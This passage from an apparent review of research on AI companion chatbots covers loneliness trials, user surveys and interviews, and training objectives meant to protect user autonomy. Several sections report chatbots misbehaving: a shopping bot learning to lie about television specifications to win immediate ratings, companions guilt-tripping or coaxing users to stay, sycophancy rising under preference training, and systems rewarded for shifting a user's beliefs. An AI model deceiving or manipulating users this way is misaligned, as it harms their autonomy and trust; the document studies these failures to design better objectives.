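The effect is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. It is also unclear which chatbot caused the difference, because the researchers asked about social satisfaction in weekly surveys, and people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The neutral chatbot could have raised satisfaction by helping people think through their quarrels, rather than the other chatbot lowering it.

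In Ibrahim and colleagues' American trial, people felt increasingly understood by both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot, even though neither could remember earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues' British trial found the opposite trend, however warm or cold the chatbot was. The topics may explain the difference, since everyone in the American trial discussed personal matters, while half of the British participants discussed policy. The choice of model may also have mattered, as the American trial used GPT-4o. It is therefore too early to say that companions generally become less satisfying as conversation partners.

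### After the payments stopped

Only one of these trials checked whether people continued their assigned activity when nobody was paying them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, they asked participants who had completed it whether they had continued.

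Of the 65 chatbot users who replied, 14 (22%) had continued using Replika, and 6 were still using it. Of the 65 players who replied, 40 (62%) had continued with the word games, and 26 were still playing. This is close to a free-choice measure, although it relies on self-reports. Far fewer people continued with Replika than with the word games, even though Replika has relationship levels and daily rewards.

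The result counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion will hook an average adult. It is weaker evidence about the people critics worry about most, because Guingrich and Graziano chose who would use Replika, and people who download a companion for themselves usually have a reason to want one. The payment may also have mattered. Participants could earn $110 plus weekly bonuses for daily use, and expected rewards for doing an activity are the kind that most reliably reduced free choice in the laboratory. Both groups got the same pay, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, but the 22% might have been higher among people who had tried Replika unpaid.

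Guingrich and Graziano found no clear difference between the groups during the trial in loneliness, social health, or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. With 155 people finishing, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.45, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

The one difference was that chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and after two (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). The gap was gone by the end of the third week. If companions satisfied the need for relatedness so well that people stopped looking for it elsewhere, chatbot users should have expressed a weaker wish for company.

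Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships. But the standard measure of social health didn't show the same link, so these people may simply have been more inclined to credit the chatbot.

People can quickly become attached to a chatbot when they set out to. In Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues' *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as usual. Over five weeks, attachment rose from its starting level by 33 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. For someone who started at 2 on the five-point scale, that would be about two thirds of a point more. The suggested activities included trying to build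 a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some of the increase reflects people succeeding at what the researchers had asked them to do. The comparison group also answered questions about AI in general instead of one particular chatbot. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary of the study, dependence on the chatbot did not rise significantly, and chatbot users came to like spending time with other people more.

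### Loneliness and the alternative

The trials seem to contradict each other most on loneliness. Julian De Freitas and two of his co-authors on the goodbye experiments also worked on *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which includes a seven-day study with a control condition. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues found no such benefit from a chatbot. They assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a random fellow student, or writing a brief journal entry.

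| Trial | Length | Chatbot compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 7 days | A control condition | Lower with the chatbot |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | A daily journal entry | No clear difference |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | A fellow student | Lower with the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No clear difference in social health |

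Only the shortest trial found a benefit, which would make sense if the comfort of a chatbot wears off. But the trials also differ in what they measured. Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately before and after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved mood in the moment but did not improve health over the month. So a companion may well make someone less lonely for an evening, which could be worthwhile in itself, but leave them about as lonely as before after several weeks.

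The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. In Li and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student, and by around 2% among both the chatbot users and the journal writers, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the journal group, a researcher might have credited the chatbot with the 2% fall. The amount of conversation doesn't explain the gap between the two texting groups, since both exchanged eight to ten messages a day, as PsyPost reports. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the lead author says the researchers had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student would.

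A new student has unusually good reasons to welcome a message from another one, who is probably also short of friends and may live in the next building. Messages from an assigned stranger might help a 50-year-old less. But in the trial, students missed out on a reduction in loneliness when they texted a chatbot instead of a classmate, though not when they texted it instead of keeping a journal.

Older people who live alone may have fewer alternatives, so a companion could help them more, but the trials are too small to show this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials of chatbots and robots, with 95 people in each arm. The average effect on loneliness was a *g* of −0.67, which would be a sizeable reduction, but the confidence interval (−2.57 to 1.23) includes both a very large benefit and serious harm. *A scoping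 review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 people over 60 who lived alone with chronic pain. All of them talked to a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly among those who had an enhanced version of the routine. Like the two four-week trials, it had no group without an AI to talk to.

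## Surveys, diaries and usage records

Few of the trials lasted longer than five weeks, and in most of them the researchers decided who would talk to which chatbot. Surveys and interviews reach people who chose a companion themselves, some of whom have used it for a year or more. But if these people are lonelier than others, it's hard to tell whether the companion made them lonelier or they chose it because they were already lonely.

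Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a village are lonely, and 30% of them use a companion, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 140 users, 60 are lonely (43%). Of the 860 non-users, 140 are lonely (16%). A survey would make the companion look harmful even if the companion had no effect on anyone. It would still look harmful if it had cured ten of its users of loneliness, because 36% of users would still be lonely. Fang and colleagues' finding that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer finished the month lonelier has the same problem, because a bad month could have made them both lonelier and more talkative.

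### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these people, 237 also donated chat logs, which came to 464,687 messages. To measure well-being, the researchers averaged people's agreement with six statements about things like mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life, on a seven-point scale. They identified companionship in three ways:

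| Sign of companionship | How common it was | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| User's main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | 0.48 points lower |
| User's own description of the relationship, such as "friend" | 51.0% of users | 0.32 points lower |
| Share of donated chats that involved companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | 0.27 points lower per standard deviation |

The correlation is fairly convincing because it has the same direction on all three measures. The half-point gap in the first row is roughly a third of a standard deviation.

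However, the size of that gap depends on a debatable adjustment for how intensively people use chatbots. The intensity scale covers feelings as well as hours, including pride in using chatbots. People with higher intensity scores reported higher well-being, perhaps because contented people are more willing to say they are proud of things. In models that leave intensity out, people who came mainly for companionship scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points below other users.

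The chat logs probably make companionship look more common than it is. About 80% of the donated sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, and 68% involved romantic role-play. But many people use Character.AI to write stories with a character, and the software that sorted the chats may classify a scene in which a knight comforts a wounded friend as emotional support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this behaviour is part of the story.

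The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who confided more in chatbots. At an average level of self-disclosure, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.28 points lower on well-being than other users. The published estimates imply that they scored 0.66 points lower among people who disclosed one standard deviation more than average, and 0.10 points higher among those who disclosed one standard deviation less. But this pattern was clear only when companionship users were identified by their main reason for using chatbots, a group of about 130 people, and not when they were identified by how they described the relationship.

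People who confided most in their AI companions were probably unhappy before they opened the app. Of the most revealing conversations in the logs, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. Earlier unhappiness would explain more simply why confiding went with feeling worse, a pattern the researchers see as a possible warning sign because confiding in friends usually goes with feeling better.

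It would be natural to expect the worst results among people with few friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports something like this, but the paper doesn't support it. People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to come for companionship, and their well-being was lower in general. But the link between companionship and well-being was about the same however many close ties people had. For intensive use, the estimates even point the other way:

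link between intensity and well-being = 0.25 − 0.11 × close ties

Close ties are measured here in standard deviations from the average. For someone one standard deviation below average, more intensive use goes with well-being 0.36 points higher, and for someone one standard deviation above, 0.14 points higher. Zhang and colleagues read the same estimate as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. It could equally mean that people with few friends benefit more from heavy use, and a single survey can't show which reading is right.

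### A year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the others were no longer active on the website where they were recruited. Of the 439, 108 (25%) had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who had come mainly for companionship were not more likely to have done so. This is surprising if companionship is what makes these products hard to leave.

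After adjusting for well-being at the start and for later use, the researchers found no clear direct link between earlier use and later well-being. For intensity, the estimate was −0.03 standard deviations, and its *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.06. The paper's case that continued use does harm depends on an indirect link:

indirect link = (link between earlier and later use) × (link between later use and later well-being)

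Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had slightly lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives −0.03 for intensity, −0.02 for companionship (as judged from people's own descriptions) and −0.02 for self-disclosure, all very small. At −0.03, someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.04 points lower on the seven-point well-being scale.

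The second link is also weak evidence of cause and effect, because later use and later well-being were measured in the same survey. If a man lost his job in the tenth month, felt miserable and started talking to a character every night, his answers would strengthen the indirect link even though his misery came first. The model doesn't test whether people with low well-being at the start went on to use chatbots more.

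Zhang and colleagues also argue that chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and those who did had lower well-being. This gives another indirect link of about −0.02. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. The same pattern would also appear if people used chatbots more because they had already lost company for other reasons, such as friends moving away.

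To check whether timing mattered, they repeated the analysis with simulated levels of use between the two surveys. Use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as the simulated level drew more on the first survey. One would expect this if unhappiness leads people to use chatbots, or if chatbots do harm that fades within months.

The people who returned for the second survey had also been unhappier at the start, and had used AI companions less, than those who didn't return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the second survey still contains fewer of the heavy users whom critics worry about most.

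### Which comes first

A better way to separate cause from effect is to measure loneliness and use several times and see which tends to change first. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

later use = *a* × earlier use + *b* × earlier loneliness

later loneliness = *c* × earlier loneliness + *d* × earlier use

Both *b* and *d* can be positive. A positive *b* means that lonely people go on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict, and a positive *d* means that heavy users go on to become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict.

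In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year to test whether social use of chatbots predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict feeling less connected.

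The support for reverse causation therefore comes from the more reliable of the two measures. The single question may still have detected a real effect, since a feeling of isolation can change faster than a person's social life. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn suggests that lonely people turn to AI and may become lonelier as a result. She and Folk call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

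Repeated surveys also can't rule out a third cause that changes during the year. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in spring, he may chat more by summer and feel lonelier by autumn, and the chatting would appear in the model to have caused the loneliness. Random assignment avoids this problem, but the trials that used it were much shorter and mostly found no clear effect on loneliness.

### How the pressure to stay feels

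Interviews can show what it is like to want to leave a companion and fail, which a well-being score doesn't capture. Chen and Hiniker's *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) follows the relationships of 16 young adults whose companions coaxed them to stay. Thirteen had conflicts with their companion and seven broke up with it, but five of those seven later went back. One woman compared the difficulty of living without hers to taking drugs. Another put her phone in a drawer so she could study.

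Some of the pressure came from what the companions wrote. In the first paper, Chen and Hiniker describe a companion that asked a woman every morning whether she really loved it and wouldn't accept her answer. Another blocked its user when they argued. Making up with it used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

But users sometimes wanted more attachment than the chatbot offered. One woman told DeepSeek's general-purpose chatbot that she loved it. For three or four days it gently refused her and advised her to love someone in the real world, but she kept asking until it agreed to be with her. Another woman, angry with her companion, said she was going to bed and became more upset when he simply wished her goodnight. Six of the 16 had their relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companion that threatened suicide was a character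 that another user had created, based on a mentally ill figure in a book. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that engagement optimisation caused the pressure, though the dispute that ended at a paywall is suspicious.

They also show how hard it can be to judge whether someone is acting autonomously. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he couldn't stop using his companions and hated lying about them to friends who disapproved of AI. He seems to have been acting against his own wishes, but talking to the companions helped him through autistic meltdowns, and his family encouraged it. If he wanted to quit mainly because his friends disapproved, quitting might have been the less autonomous choice.

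*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users in which guilt is more prominent. One respondent felt that trying to stop meant "abandoning someone". Another had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it. When users tried to delete their accounts, the site warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". In the goodbye experiments, an unfamiliar chatbot's claim to need the user had the smallest effect of the five manipulative lines. The survey responses fit the guess that guilt needs a longer relationship to be effective.

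### Who takes part

Bhat classified 77% of the respondents under "loss of relational control and addictive behavior", but that isn't an estimate for all Character.AI users, because the survey recruited people from two Reddit forums, one of them for people recovering from their use of the app. If 5% of all users felt unable to stop, and they were 20 times as likely as others to answer, they would make up about half of the sample. Bhat also coded the answers alone, collected no ages or other demographic details, and presents the results as hypotheses for others to test.

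Some of the categories are hard to interpret even within the sample. One category, covering 64% of respondents, combines people who used characters to practise opening up with people who had stopped talking to anyone else, so the figure doesn't measure either benefit or harm.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and contacted some people who had already written publicly about their relationships. People who tried a companion and quickly lost interest would be unlikely to sign up. A study of sixteen people can still show that an experience exists and suggest how it comes about, which is useful for designing experiments.

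The Stanford-led surveys are a better guide to ordinary users, because their participants didn't come from forums about companions or quitting. But they cover only American adults who take paid online surveys and use Character.AI. Users create that product's characters, so the results may not apply to Replika, let alone ChatGPT. The chat logs come from an even narrower group, who installed a browser extension, chose which conversations to share and were paid $20. None of the surveys can establish how often companions cause problems for children.

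### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether people can be addicted to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the addiction as real and distinguishes three kinds: escaping into role-play, treating a chatbot as a friend or partner, and asking it endless questions. Only the second depends on a relationship with the chatbot. According to a summary by Neuroscience News, the researchers compared hundreds of users' experiences with the standard signs of behavioural addiction, such as conflict with work or relationships and failed attempts to quit.

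Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues make the sceptical case in a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), they compared strict definitions with what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured, and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these machines but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

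In psychology, an attachment is more than fondness or frequent use. A person who is attached to someone:

- wants to stay close to them
- turns to them for comfort in distress
- feels safe enough, because of them, to explore the world
- is distressed by separation

Addiction means more than heavy use. It involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm. A woman who talks to a companion whenever she needs reassurance isn't addicted for that reason alone.

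By these definitions, the evidence from trials and surveys is thin. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was sadness that the conversations were over, which covers only the last of the four signs of attachment. A quarter of the returning Character.AI users had quit within a year, which suggests that many people can stop but doesn't show how hard they found it.

But failing to demonstrate addiction doesn't rule it out. The review covers research only up to 2025 and isn't presented as exhaustive. Its set of studies had to be reconstructed because the records of the original search were lost. A few of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed seem to come close to the strict definitions. The woman who fell in love with DeepSeek's chatbot messaged it at all hours, went to it for comfort, felt braver because of it, and described losing part of their conversation as a major blow. Another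 participant skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to chat with her companion. One of Bhat's respondents still craved Character.AI after almost half a year in a rehabilitation centre.

Both sides could therefore be right. Some people describe experiences that look like addiction, but the existing studies can't show how many such people there are or whether they have a separate disorder. A depressed person may stay up all night chatting with an AI companion for the same reason another stays up watching television, and treating the chatting as the illness could miss the cause. Whether these people have a separate disorder matters for treatment, but less for autonomy. A man who means to stop at eleven and regularly stays until midnight has some trouble controlling his use, whether or not a clinician would call it an addiction.

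### Benefits that users describe

Many of the same people are glad to have their companions. In one of the 12 reviewed studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate support from the chatbot. Most of the 16 interviewees thought that their relationship had done them good overall. One woman took her medication more regularly because her companion reminded her. Another learned to tell people when she was upset instead of exploding later.

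These reports have the same weakness as reports of harm, since nobody knows how the users would have fared without a companion. Users and clinicians may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. One man credited his companion with easing his anxiety so much that he gave up medication and therapy. He was pleased, but Chen and Hiniker point out that patients should usually make such decisions with their therapist.

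The same companion can both benefit a user and displace other activities. One woman texted her Replika every night for a summer, giving up video games and calls with friends to do so. It gave her pep talks about how funny and clever she was. She deleted the app after her exams, so the company would count her as a lost user in its retention figures, but she started college with more confidence and made many friends.

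## Training objectives that protect autonomy

Engineers have tested several training objectives that companies could use for companions instead of conversation length or retention. Most of the tests involved shopping advice, computer games or programming, and few involved anything like a companion.

### Asking later

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that ratings given on the spot favour instant gratification and miss slower costs to people's thinking, relationships, mood and agency. An obvious remedy is to ask later:

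reward for a reply = the user's rating of the conversation *k* days afterwards

Real answers take time to arrive, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to learn from it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate the wait. In their main test, a chatbot advises a customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution but can't see the specifications herself. If she rates the chat immediately, she can only rate what she expects to happen. If she rates it in hindsight, she knows how the purchase turned out:

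immediate rating = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight rating = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *U*(*s*) is the value of outcome *s* to her, *b*(*s*) is how likely she thinks it is after talking to the chatbot, and *p*(*s*) is how likely it is in a separate simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. Suppose the right television is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A chatbot that makes her 90% sure of getting the right one, even by lying, scores 0.8 immediately. If the true chance is 30%, it scores −0.4 in hindsight, and lying can't raise that score.

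A larger language model played the customers and simulated what happened after they bought. Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
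|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People could only pick from set questions, and the replies were written in advance. Even so, a company that looked only at immediate ratings (the first row) would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

Hindsight is harder to simulate for a companion. Whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on what a chatbot says about it. But when someone talks to a companion every night, the outcome includes how she feels about it, and the conversations change those feelings. A simulation has to account for the conversations to predict her feelings, but then whatever swayed her can also bias the simulation.

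Ratings from real users suggest that asking people to judge a conversation later would catch some harms and miss others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. When people had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, for example by sending an ex-partner a message it had drafted, approval was well below average. Some of that drop is expected because the classifier looked for expressions of regret. But when people had adopted a false belief, approval was above average, presumably because they still held it, so asking them a week later wouldn't help if the belief lasted longer than that.

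Later ratings are also noisy, because a rating of a whole week covers hundreds of replies. Suppose that a certain kind of reply raises the chance of another message from 50% to 55%, and raises the user's rating of her week by 0.2 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect, a company would need about 1,600 people per group for the messages and 157,000 for the ratings. People who have quit may not answer. A reward model that predicts later ratings from the text of conversations would make better use of scarce answers, but the chatbot would be trained to raise the predicted ratings rather than users' actual ones.

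### Letting people leave

Chai's continuation label counts a reply as a success if the user sends at least *K* more messages, even if she has already said goodnight. A company could stop counting at the goodbye. If reply number *e* answers the goodbye, earlier replies get:

label for reply *i* = 1 if *e* − *i* ≥ *K*, and no label otherwise

The reply to the goodbye, and any after it, get:

score = −*c* × (number of messages the user sends afterwards)

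If *c* is zero, training ignores what happens after the goodbye, and other parts of the reward, such as ratings, determine which farewell is best. If *c* is positive, the chatbot loses points for drawing people back in. Suppose the last message from the woman who got six replies in the earlier example was a goodbye. Reply 5, which solved her problem, would drop out of the training data instead of counting as a failure.

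This rule has not yet been tested directly, but the goodbye experiments suggest that it would matter. People wrote several more messages after the companion hinted that there was more to say, so a continuation label with a small *K* would tend to favour such hints.

The rule's main weakness is that most people leave without saying goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues found. Some people also say goodbye because the last reply annoyed them, and dropping that reply from the data hides the problem. Software may also mistake a goodbye inside a role-play for a real one, or the reverse.

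A chatbot trained this way could learn to keep people from starting to say goodbye, for instance by beginning a story just before they would have left. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift in their booking chatbot once a filter stopped it from lying. The company could ask users at the start when they want to stop, which would give it a signal that the chatbot can't delay.

### Two replies to "thanks, goodnight"

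Suppose a user writes "thanks, goodnight" and the chatbot drafts two replies. One wishes her a good night, and the other says the chatbot has been meaning to tell her something. This example uses invented values, *K* = 2 and *c* = 0.1.

| | Plain goodnight | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least two more messages | 3% | 60% |
| Further messages, on average | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Next-day rating of how the evening ended (0 to 100) | 75 | 55 |
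| **Score under the continuation label** | 0.03 | **0.60** |
| **Score under later judgement** (rating ÷ 100) | **0.75** | 0.55 |
| **Score under the exit rule** | **−0.02** | −0.35 |

The continuation label picks the hint, and both alternatives pick the plain goodnight. With *c* = 0 the exit rule would score them equally.

A company might prefer to keep the continuation label and add the later rating to it, with some weight *w*. The plain goodnight then wins only if:

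0.03 + 0.75*w* > 0.60 + 0.55*w*

This requires *w* to be above 2.85. At equal weights the hint still scores much higher, so adding a question about well-being to an engagement target may change very little.

The two alternatives can also disagree with each other. The hint's average of 55 assumes that the 60% who stayed rated the evening 45 on average and the rest rated it 70. If those who stayed had rated it 80, the hint's average would be 76, and selecting by later judgement would favour the hint. The exit rule would still favour the plain goodnight. Which is right depends on whether the user's plan at eleven o'clock should count for more than her opinion the next morning.

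### A limit on dependence

Engineers could also leave the main target alone and limit the damage. They would make replies as helpful as possible (*H*) while keeping some measure of dependence or displacement (*D*) at or below a limit (*L*):

maximise average *H*, subject to average *D* ≤ *L*

In training, the limit becomes a penalty with weight λ:

score = *H* − λ × (*D* − *L*)

The engineers subtract λ times a reply's dependence score from its helpfulness score. They raise λ when dependence is above the limit and lower it when dependence is below the limit, but never let it fall below zero. Suppose one reply scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for dependence, and another scores 7 and 1. The second reply has the higher total once λ exceeds 0.25.

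Researchers have tried this with sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) caps sycophancy at its level before preference training, so that training can't make a model agree more often with users who are wrong. The resulting penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), filtering the training data and penalising individual answers didn't help, apparently because very few examples looked sycophantic on their own. Penalising the model for relying on an internal "sycophancy direction", similar to the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to adjust warmth, stopped sycophancy from rising and preserved the other gains from training. This is encouraging for companions, because dependence could also build up from replies that each look harmless.

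Dependence is harder to measure than agreement, however. *Who's in Charge?* uses a language model to grade users' reliance from none to severe, where "mild" includes habitual checking and "severe" means the person can't get through the day without the chatbot. Across all the scales in the paper, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. With only four levels, that isn't a very demanding standard, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The model also grades each conversation separately, although dependence develops over many conversations.

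Displacement doesn't show up in chats unless users mention it. To detect it, a company would have to ask users how they spend their time and compare their answers with those of similar people who don't have the companion. Even that could miss an effect, since users of Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable chatbot saw other people as much as before but enjoyed it less.

A limit on the average score can also allow serious harm to a few users. If 2% of users score 90 on a 100-point dependence scale and everyone else scores 5, the average is 6.7, which is under a limit of 10. A limit on the share of users above some threshold would be safer, given that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target such a minority.

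### Control over one's own future

Some computer scientists would reward an assistant for increasing a person's power to shape what happens next, without guessing what the person wants. They call this empowerment and measure it with mutual information, which is how much knowing someone's action *a* tells you about the later state of the world *s*:

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) ÷ *p*(*s*)]

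The man who means to stop chatting at eleven might try to leave then on half of all nights and decide to stay until midnight on the other half. If he always does what he decided, his decision carries 1 bit of information about when he goes to bed. If the companion's parting lines keep him up on half of the nights when he tries to leave, this falls to 0.31 bits. If they always keep him up, it falls to zero, because his decision no longer affects when he goes to bed.

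The original definition takes the highest value of *I* that a person could reach by varying their actions. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use people's actual behaviour instead, because it is much easier to estimate. Their software learns to predict the future twice, once knowing what the person just did and once without knowing it. The assistant's reward is the gap between the two:

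reward = log [*P*(future | situation, person's action) ÷ *P*(future | situation)]

The tests of this method used simulated people. In a grid puzzle, the assistant moved blocks out of the way of someone trying to reach a goal, and the method still worked with up to ten blocks, where earlier methods failed. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the pair scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random. The assistant learned to follow the other player's lead, for example by waiting for them to put an onion in a pot before adding one itself.

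Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, brought the idea to language models that suggest computer code. They reasoned that programmers gain little from typing what anyone could predict, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins. From programs that had already been written, they trained it on the longest continuation of *i* text fragments for which:

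−log *P*(next *i* fragments | program so far) < η

A higher threshold η lets the assistant write more before it hands back control. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more than an untrained one whose suggestions were capped at 20 fragments. They accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and those were about half as long, so people may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less.

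Effective empowerment has odd consequences for a companion. A man who goes to bed at eleven every night has no effective empowerment over his bedtime, because his action never varies and so carries no information. An assistant that maximised the measure would score higher if his bedtime varied. The original definition avoids this by counting what he could do rather than what he does. But both versions favour keeping options open, and many good decisions close them. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely.

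The choice of which futures to count also matters a lot. A company mostly sees the chat. If it counts only the rest of the conversation, a role-play that the user can steer anywhere scores very well, even if she has stopped going out. Upset people are hard to predict, so a confusing or upsetting reply can also score well under Ellis and colleagues' shortcut, which treats unpredictability as a sign of control.

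Training objectives should also account for the power of people around the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant serving one person can reduce the influence of others nearby. A companion that helps someone get their way in every argument at home might likewise reduce their partner's influence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure based on how wide a range of goals people can reach, combined fairly across people and over time. This looks better suited to companions, but a company would need a good model of its users' lives to calculate it. *Who's in Charge?* also points out that safety should come before empowerment in a crisis.

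### Written principles

The most direct approach is to write down what the chatbot should do, such as "when the user says they are leaving, let them go". A second language model then reads pairs of replies, picks the one that follows the principle better, and its choices train the reward model:

score = quality + *w* × (probability that the reply follows the principle)

A principle can cover cases that usage data miss, including the user who hints that she is tired but never says goodbye. Outsiders can also read it and argue with it, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model. (The rules that companies have published, and tests of whether chatbots follow them, come later.)

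The evidence on whether principles work is mixed. Williams and colleagues tested a filter in which a judging model discarded conversations that broke a written list of principles. It did no better overall than their other filters, including one that simply told the model to look for harm. In their therapy setting, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filters let through.

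General principles may also be too vague to protect autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies on 360 invented conversations in which a chatbot might, for instance, make a moral decision for the user. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A selector that always rejected such replies did far better, but the same grader made the selections and marked the results, so this doesn't show that a trained model would learn the rule.

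A grader can easily check a transcript against the rule "Let people leave", but to apply "Do not encourage unhealthy reliance" it has to decide what is unhealthy for someone it knows from one conversation. A company would probably do best to use a few narrow rules about behaviour it can observe, and to keep some measure out of training so that it can notice if the chatbot has learned to satisfy the rules without serving their purpose.

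### Preferences that the companion changes

All of these objectives become harder to apply if the companion changes what its users want. This already happens to some extent. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot made participants more inclined to seek companionship from AI. If a woman wants one evening a week with a companion in January and every evening by June, it isn't clear which wish the company should serve.

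Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat this as a choice of judge. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R*θ for how someone in that state would score what the system does. Their candidates include:

| Whose judgement counts | What training maximises | How it could go wrong for a companion |
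|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Total *R*θ at θ₀ | Keeps giving a grieving man what he wanted in his worst week |
| The person at each moment | Total *R*θ at θₜ | Pays to change people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Total *R*θ at the final θ | Accepts any influence that leaves them satisfied |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Average *R*θ over those states of mind | Gives no credit for helping someone change for the better |
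| Every version of the person | At least as good as no AI under every *R*θ | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

One of their examples shows the risk of scoring a system at each step by the user's preferences at that step. Bob would initially give the system −100 for drawing him into conspiracy theories, but once he believes them, he gives it +100 for each further one. Over three steps, the system's total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so this scoring rewards converting him, although he would have objected at the start.

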